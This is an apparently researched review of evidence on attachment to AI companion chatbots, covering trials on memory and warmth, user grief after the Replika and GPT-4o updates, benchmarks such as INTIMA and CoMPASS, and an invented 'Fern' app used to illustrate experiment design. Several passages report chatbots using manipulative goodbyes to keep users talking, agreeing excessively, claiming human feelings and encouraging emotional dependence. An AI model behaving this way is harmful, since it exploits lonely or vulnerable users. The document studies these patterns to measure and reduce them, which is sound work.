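Kirk and colleagues varied both memory and warmth in the same randomised trial. For about half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation, including facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had claimed about itself. From the second day, the chatbot received these summaries and an instruction to use them. For the other half, the chatbot began every session with no record of earlier ones.

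Participants noticed whether their chatbot had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose chatbot had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, while the others averaged 33.0. The table compares the effects of memory with those of warmth, in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| What participants rated | Memory minus no memory | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | No significant difference | +5.44 |
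| How engaging it was | No significant difference | +7.40 |
| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +4.53 | +11.01 |

Memory led people to see the chatbot slightly more as a friend, an effect about a fifth the size of that of warmth. Kirk and colleagues describe memory's other effects, including those on emotional and social health, as mostly null.

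The trial was large enough for these null results to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for warmth's effect on likeability extended about two points either side of the estimate, and the memory comparison had more people in each group. If the interval for memory's effect was no wider and included zero, its upper end was at most about four points, which is less than the effect of warmth.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version found it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. That is about a quarter of the 50.6-point difference that real memory made. A sentence like "I know how much this has been weighing on you" can sound as if it draws on weeks of conversation, even when it is based only on the last message.

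This illusion probably exists, but it doesn't explain the null results very well. If feeling remembered made people like a chatbot, the 50.6-point difference should have shown up in how much they liked it, and it didn't. It seems more likely that being remembered in this way doesn't matter much to people who have recently met a chatbot.

### Was a month long enough?

Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which is little shared history. Half the participants spent that time debating government policy, so their chatbots had even less personal information to remember. By contrast, Guo and colleagues interviewed one user who had conversations of up to about 1,000 turns and another who had been attached to the same character, across several products, for six or seven years.

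HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users of AI companions. Their relationships with the companions seemed to go through the stages of close human relationships, with emotional reliance deepening gradually.

On the other hand, a month was long enough for warmth to affect attachment. Memory could still need longer, because its value should grow with the amount there is to remember, but in that case its effects should have begun to grow during the trial. After the first week, the chatbots with memory had only a few conversations to draw on, yet the friend-or-tool ratings were stable from then on.

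The researchers paid participants to come back, so the trial also couldn't test whether memory keeps people from leaving. Nor did anyone get used to a chatbot that remembered them and then lose it.

### Remembering at the wrong moment

Memory may also have had little average effect because some memories pleased people and others annoyed them. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. These eight liked it when a chatbot returned to something they had shared. One was pleased to be asked whether the latest batch of jasmine had dried. Another described a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture without mentioning that he had done it before.

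Users also described memories that were accurate but unwelcome. A companion asked one user "are you okay?" during a happy karaoke session because she had been low two days earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink, but the companion kept repeating an old warning about cold drinks. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. One person reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days.

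Eight people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but the examples help explain why a chatbot that remembers more isn't necessarily better company. It also has to judge when to mention what it remembers, as a friend does by not bringing up someone's bad week at a party.

Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into Reconsider, a set of instructions for language models. Before using a memory, the model should check whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it adds anything, whether this is the right moment, and how much can be inferred from it. The model can then ignore the memory, mention it, let it shape the reply without saying so, or ask the user first.

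They tested the instructions on 80 invented scenarios with five models, using two other models as judges. GPT-6 Pro chose the reply written with Reconsider in 36.5% of the pairs and the ordinary reply in 21.3%. Fable 5.1 chose the Reconsider reply in 50.8% and the ordinary reply in 28.0%. The rest were ties.

Much of this advantage may come from the general advice about conversation in Reconsider rather than the parts about memory. For two of the models, the researchers made a version without the memory parts. The full version beat it by only 5.6 or 7.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, compared with about 22 or 20 points over the same models' ordinary replies. No users rated the replies, so the study can't show whether better-timed memories would make people like a companion more or grow more attached to it.

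### Users who remember for the chatbot

Forgetting seems to matter more to people who are already attached. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues judged were probably written by teenagers, one user kept reminding a character of their shared past, and it kept forgetting. The researchers call this a form of emotional labour because the user has to keep track of that past alone.

Other users tried to protect the history themselves. One thought they had only hidden their older chats, then found that most had disappeared. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. One built a replacement for the platform with an AI coding tool because they found it intolerable to wait for access to return.

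These accounts show that a bond can survive a chatbot's poor memory, since people wouldn't go to such trouble for a character they didn't care about. They also suggest that the trial may have found so little because it began with strangers, and memory might do more to maintain a relationship than to start one. But users who got bored with a forgetful chatbot and left would rarely appear in these posts.

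The effort of starting again can't fully explain why these users stayed. One said they could recreate their character on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Copying the text would have preserved the facts of the relationship, but not the model that wrote the character's side.

### When an update changes the persona

Updates provide the best evidence of how the model contributes to a persona's continuity. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

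De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February of that year. Posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so this particular change probably caused the reaction.

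Some of the anger was surely about losing a feature people had paid for. But users of the free version, who had never had erotic roleplay, also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people felt they had lost the original companion. They cite research, some of it on relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases, showing that people are more likely to see someone as a different person after a change in morality or personality than after a change in memory.

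This fits the trial, in which changing the chatbot's manner affected attachment far more than giving it a memory did. It also fits Namvarpour's study, in which one user wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back, and another considered a character dead after an update changed its personality.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 followed a similar course. OpenAI restored the model for paying users after protests. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that OpenAI later scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026. It also describes Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, whose members grieved for the model as people grieve for a dead friend.

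A later study by De Freitas's team, which Boles describes, compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika's starting figure is about half that in the earlier analysis, so the size of the rise probably depends on how the software classifies posts. Among posts that expressed a loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which are signs of distress but don't establish a diagnosis.

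OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning. That might be one reason the reaction to GPT-5 was milder, but ChatGPT is also less focused on intimate relationships. Two events aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The posts also can't show how many users grieved. The first analysis covered 3,784 people, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users the article reports for Replika, and people with a complaint are more likely to post. De Freitas told Boles that heavy users probably react more strongly than average, perhaps partly because they have fewer friends offline.

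### Losing a television character

Viewers can also be upset when a character leaves or a series ends, which researchers call a parasocial breakup. In *The developmental course of a parasocial relationship*, the thesis that followed 80 students through a season of television, breakup distress was generally modest when viewing ended and fell slightly over the next two weeks. It was stronger among students who found the lead character more attractive and more similar to themselves.

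So attraction is associated with both the strength of the bond and distress at losing the persona. But we can't conclude that losing a chatbot hurts more than losing a character, because the students spent a few weeks watching a programme the researcher had chosen, while the Replika users had picked their companions and many had paid for them.

De Freitas and colleagues made a fairer comparison by asking the same 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion, a pet and several favourite products would cease to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. It was also higher for Replika than for a favourite game character. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika (75 for both), so the difference in mourning was not just annoyance at losing something useful.

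These users came from Replika's official online communities, and people are often bad at predicting their own feelings. In a related survey of 101 Replika users on Reddit, participants felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests they were an unusual group.

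Losing a chatbot also differs from losing a character in ways that these scores don't capture. When a character leaves a series, the old episodes stay the same, and viewers have no reason to feel rejected. After an update, a chatbot still answers under the companion's name, but it may reject affection it accepted the day before. The user may also lose the record of years of confidences, whereas a viewer never confided in the character.

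### When a service closes or changes hands

When a companion app shuts down, users can lose both the persona and its memories. After the app Soulmate closed in 2023, users mourned their companions as if they had died, according to press coverage cited by Kirk and colleagues.

Character.AI came close to the same end. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. The company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer was found.

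Character.AI has since found a buyer. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, identifies the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company about which little is known. The Character.AI team's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million and reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts.

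The sale is not yet final. State regulators oppose it, the bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month. If it goes through, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and the buyer will also get the AI models. Their companions would then have everything needed for continuity, at least until the new owner changes something. The sale excludes accounts belonging to users under 18, so the new owner would have no chat histories from which to continue those relationships.

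Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how these relationships end. They studied online companion communities and concluded that how people make sense of an ending depends partly on whether they think it is final and whom or what they hold responsible. It was unclear whether Replika's update and GPT-4o's withdrawal were final, since both companies partly reversed their decisions after users had started to grieve.

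How the chatbot behaves at the end may also matter. When participants in Kirk's trial said goodbye before the servers shut down, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions. The coldest version had answered their farewell as formally as it had spoken all month.

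## Diagnosing a companion chatbot and choosing what to change

If some users become dependent on a companion chatbot, its maker has to decide which feature to change. The published experiments suggest starting with warmth, but they tested particular chatbots and users, and another product may work differently. To test its own product, the maker can list the features, measure attraction and attachment separately, and change one feature at a time for randomly chosen users. It should then follow those users for weeks.

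### Listing the features

Suppose a company runs a companion app called Fern. The app and all its numbers are invented. The company first sorts Fern's features by how each might create attachment.

| Possible route to attachment | Fern's features | What to ask users |
|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | An affectionate character that jokes and agrees with almost everything | Could Fern be a friend? |
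| Physical attraction | A portrait and an optional voice | Is the portrait appealing? Is the voice? |
| Task attraction | Reminders, recipes and help with letters | Does Fern get things done? |
| Replies | Answers that fit each message, and "before you go" when someone says goodbye | Do you feel understood? Is it hard to leave? |
| Memory | Facts about the user, saved indefinitely | Does Fern remember what matters to you? |

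The table contains guesses for the experiment to test, and some features could go in more than one row. Remembering a user's birthday, for example, depends on memory but also makes Fern seem friendlier.

The company needs separate scales for the three attractions, the parasocial relationship and emotional dependence, with no question repeated in different words. It should ask about attraction in the first week and about the bond later, so that an established bond is less likely to affect the attraction ratings. It should also ask at the start and end how many hours a week people spend with others in person, because a bond is more worrying if it takes time away from friends.

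### What a survey would get wrong

The company first surveys its existing users. On a scale of emotional dependence from 0 to 100, people who have turned on Fern's voice average 46 and the others average 34. The company could easily conclude from this that the voice makes people dependent and should be removed.

But the voice could have no effect at all. Suppose people who use Fern for more than an hour a day average 55, with or without the voice, and everyone else averages 30. Heavy users like to talk to Fern while they cook or drive, so they make up 64% of the voice users but only 16% of the others. The averages are then

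.64 × 55 + .36 × 30 = 46 with the voice, and .16 × 55 + .84 × 30 = 34 without it.

The company could discover this mistake by comparing heavy voice users with heavy text users. This works only because heavy use is the one other difference between voice and text users in the example. Real users also differ in ways the company hasn't measured, such as how lonely they were when they installed the app.

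The survey would also miss the effect of warmth on dependence, because every user gets the same affectionate character. A survey can link dependence only to features that vary between users.

Fang and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data from their ChatGPT trial. Dependence was associated with how much people chose to use the chatbot, but not with the voice they were randomly assigned.

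### Changing one feature at a time

Next, 4,000 new adult users agree to take part, and the company randomly assigns 800 of them to each of five versions of Fern. One version is the current app, and each of the others changes a single feature. The company chooses new users because making a companion colder could hurt people already attached to it, as Replika's 2023 update did. These are the invented results after eight weeks.

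| Version | Social attraction (6–30) | Task attraction (6–30) | Emotional dependence (0–100) | Hours a week with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Fern | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 | 9.0 |
| Less warm | 20.4 | 21.1 | 32.0 | 9.6 |
| No voice | 21.9 | 20.9 | 37.6 | 9.0 |
| No memory between sessions | 21.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 9.1 |
| Plain goodbye | 22.0 | 21.0 | 36.6 | 9.1 |

If dependence scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 25 × √(1/800 + 1/800) = 1.25 points. A difference has to be about 2.5 points to be significant, and only the less warm version produced one that large. Social attraction also fell in that version while task attraction barely changed, as we would expect if warmth creates dependence by making Fern more likeable. Removing the voice, which had seemed from the survey to be the cause, made almost no difference.

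The effect on human contact is less clear. People using the less warm version spent 0.6 more hours a week with others, but if those hours have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 and the result could be due to chance. The company would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. An experiment large enough to show that a feature increases dependence may therefore be too small to show whether it reduces time with other people.

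The company should choose emotional dependence as its main outcome before the experiment starts, because 16 comparisons could easily produce a false positive. It should also question people who have stopped using Fern. Otherwise, the less warm group would increasingly consist of people who like a cooler chatbot.

Changing one feature at a time also can't show whether two features strengthen each other's effects. A clinging goodbye might have little effect on its own but a much larger one when it comes from an affectionate character. The company would have to test the two together to find out.

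### Testing the chatbot without users

Before the experiment, the company should check that the less warm Fern differs from the current one only as intended, since changing a model's warmth often changes how much it agrees with people. It can do this by sending both versions the same messages and scoring the replies.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) developed a test of this kind in *INTIMA*. They selected 53 detailed accounts of AI companionship from a Reddit community about ChatGPT and listed the behaviours users described, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then used three language models to generate 368 test messages expressing 31 of these behaviours.

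The researchers sent each message once to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, Qwen-3, rated every reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of the traits encourage companionship: excessive agreement, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four set boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a friend or therapist, or declining to act as a human partner.

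All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, with Gemma-3 doing so the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed love or friendship. But when users described loneliness, grief or poor mental health, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set more. A company that tested only responses to declarations of love would have missed this weakness.

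Single messages can't show how a chatbot behaves as someone becomes more attached to it. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of up to 12 exchanges, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user as one of four characters: a computer science student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer or a recently widowed retiree. Each character began with something ordinary, such as a question about homework. In the control condition, the character formed no bond with the chatbot. In the other conditions, the character gradually treated the chatbot as a person, became affectionate, let it replace other people and make decisions, or did all of these at once.

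The researchers ran every combination of character and condition five times with each of eight models, for 800 conversations in total. A judge model scored each reply 0 if it set a boundary, 1 if it was neutral, 2 if it mildly reinforced the user's behaviour and 3 if it actively reinforced it. The table shows the average scores across all five conditions.

| Model | Accepting human traits | Returning affection | Encouraging dependence | Overall |
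|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The highest overall average is only about neutral, partly because the averages include the control condition and the early, ordinary messages. When the user escalated in every way at once, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. In one such conversation, Gemini 3 Flash told the retiree, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray".

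The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of .98), but it scored the highest model 2.4 times as high as the lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge. The two judges also disagreed on the direction of 7 of the 24 effects compared. Most of the disagreement came from how they used the bottom of the scale. The main judge gave 52.4% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave that score to only 8.9%. The main judge was the same Claude model that played the user, and it might have favoured other Claude models, but GPT-5.2's similar ranking makes that less of a concern.

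Fern's makers could run the same simulated users against both versions of the app. They should include Fern's character description and saved memories, because a model's score without them is weak evidence of how a character built on it would score. They should also repeat the test whenever they change the model. Singh and colleagues tested models that were free to use in April 2026, and most companies have newer ones by now.

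Users may still become attached to a chatbot with a low score, because these tests measure what the chatbot writes, not what people feel. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that also plans to test chatbots with simulated users before release. Its researchers are studying court documents to learn how relationships with chatbots escalated in cases of alleged harm. That should make the simulations more realistic for severe cases, though perhaps less so for the much larger number of people who never end up in court.

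### How many users might a change affect?

A company can use published results to estimate how many of its users a change might affect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the number needed to harm was 23 for warmth alone, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000 users, and 11 for warmth combined with emotional topics, or about 91 per 1,000.

In these cases liking falls and distress rises, but this does not prove harm. The conversion also assumes that the company's users resemble the trial's paid UK participants, and that the versions it is choosing between differ as much as the trial's warm and cold ones.

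The number of extra cases also depends on how common the pattern would be without the warmth. Roughly 21% of people with cold chatbots showed it. If only 5% of Fern's users would show it with a cold version, the same odds ratio of 1.28 would produce about 13 extra cases per 1,000 instead of 43.

Chance adds more uncertainty. The published significance levels imply a 95% range of roughly 0 to 93 extra cases per 1,000 for warmth alone, and 26 to 169 for warmth combined with emotional topics. A company could reasonably use these figures to decide whether an experiment is worth running, but not to predict its result.

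### Does attachment do harm?

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University, separates signs of emotional overreliance from harm. It lists 14 behaviours that suggest overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether the user's feelings are justified, and 35 harms, such as distress or lost confidence. A harm counted only if it was linked to the relationship with the chatbot, so sadness about a divorce that the user merely mentioned did not count.

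The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. They found signs of overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and harm in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of those 72 contained no visible harm. Some harm may have gone unseen, because a transcript includes only what the user told the chatbot.

The two lists also overlap. "Dependency" and "attachment" both appear as harms and account for 24 of the 117 instances recorded. Emotional dependence on the AI coincided with a harm 25 times, but in 16 of these the harm was dependency or attachment, so the association comes largely from counting dependence on both lists.

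Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano looked for harm in a randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported wanting company and support more after one and two weeks (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not by the end of the trial. This temporary difference could have been good or bad, since wanting company could mean being more sociable or having an unmet need.

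Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued using it, compared with 62% of the games group. This suggests that Replika isn't unusually habit-forming for people who hadn't sought it out. But continued use doesn't measure intimacy, because people can do something every day, such as a crossword, without thinking of it as a friend.

Three weeks may be too short for harm to appear. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness, which they measured with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The analyses were exploratory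 and their results conflict, so it remains uncertain whether chatbots make people lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. The effect through in-person time was tiny, at about .02 standard deviations lower well-being for each standard deviation more engagement.

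The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time. The first survey had not asked about human contact, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether it had fallen. People who see few others may use chatbots more because they have more time. Fern's makers can avoid this problem by asking about human contact from the start.

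Some users probably face more risk than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. This too is a correlation, and people in distress have more reason to seek support.

The main drawback may be that chatbot conversations displace what people would otherwise have done with the time. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which texting a random person every day reduced loneliness and worked better than talking to a supportive chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Their emotional health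 was about the same as that of people who had only one session, which suggests that the conversations did little good rather than that they did damage.

Many users nevertheless describe real benefits. In posts that Namvarpour and colleagues judged were probably by teenagers, people found comfort in companions, explored their identity and rehearsed relationships. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* thanked a chatbot for helping her through some of the hardest times of her life. She said it had also encouraged her to talk to other people, which helped her. Singh and colleagues cite research in which some Replika users said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, along with a later article that adds important caveats. We can't tell from such accounts what would have happened without the chatbot, but a company that makes its product colder may take something valuable from these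 people.

### Comparing the possible changes

The easiest change to justify is to have the chatbot answer a farewell with a plain goodbye. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies kept people talking, but enjoyment did not explain the effect, so users would lose little without them. The company would lose some minutes of use. The change probably wouldn't weaken an existing bond much, but it would make it easier for users to end a conversation.

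Making a chatbot less warm has the best evidence for reducing attachment itself, but the effect depends on how warm the chatbot is to begin with. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so slightly toning down an extremely affectionate chatbot might increase attachment, and a company needs to try several levels.

The warm chatbots also improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones. A company could try to keep some of this benefit by removing claims of human feelings and experiences while leaving the kindness and humour. The trial changed all of these together, so nobody knows whether that would work. For people like Vera who already have a companion, the company could make a less warm version optional.

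User-controlled memory lets people see, correct, delete and export what the chatbot has stored. Memory had little effect on attachment in the trial, so giving users control of it probably won't reduce attachment much. Privacy is a better reason to offer it. Even with the cold versions included, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their other attachment scores. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control memory and take their data elsewhere, which would also make it easier to leave. However, someone might delete a history they later miss, or use an exported one to rebuild the same dependence on another app.

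Reminders that the chatbot is an AI are easy to add, but there is little reason to expect them to help much, because the young users in the Reddit posts already knew this and still felt guilt and grief. Reminders might help correct false beliefs, since a month with a warm chatbot made people slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious (by 4.9 points out of 100). They might also hurt people with nobody else to talk to, such as the user who felt sad to be venting to an AI.

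Monitoring conversations could direct help to the people who need it, but false alarms are a serious problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, language models detected 12 of the 14 signs of overreliance satisfactorily. They missed returning compulsively and feeling no need to talk to anyone else, which were the two rarest signs and among the most worrying. The test also used one message showing a sign for every four that did not, whereas only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set of conversations showed emotional dependence.

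Suppose a detector finds 80% of such messages and 80% of its alarms in the test are correct, which is close to the best result for emotional dependence. These figures imply that it wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. Among 10,000 real messages, it would correctly flag 112 and wrongly flag 493, so about four in five alarms would be false. The actual share of false alarms may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included negative messages that are hard to classify in the test.

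Acting only on repeated signs would reduce false alarms. It would also fit the data, in which five conversations contained 61% of all messages with signs of overreliance. The researchers recommend responses that become stronger as the signs build up. But even a careful system requires a company to analyse people's most private conversations, and the company could use what it learns about who is attached to sell them things.

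### What the law covers

American law on companion chatbots mainly covers reminders and suicide risk. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. By default, companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires notices at least every three hours for users of all ages. Both laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which is a narrow form of monitoring. New York's definition of an AI companion mentions remembering earlier sessions and asking unprompted questions about emotions, but the law doesn't limit these behaviors, and neither state limits how warm a chatbot can be.

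In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that covered more of these features. The rules required companies to look for signs of dependence and intervene, to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to let them delete their chat history. They also prohibited companies from obstructing users who want to leave, which would rule out many of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.
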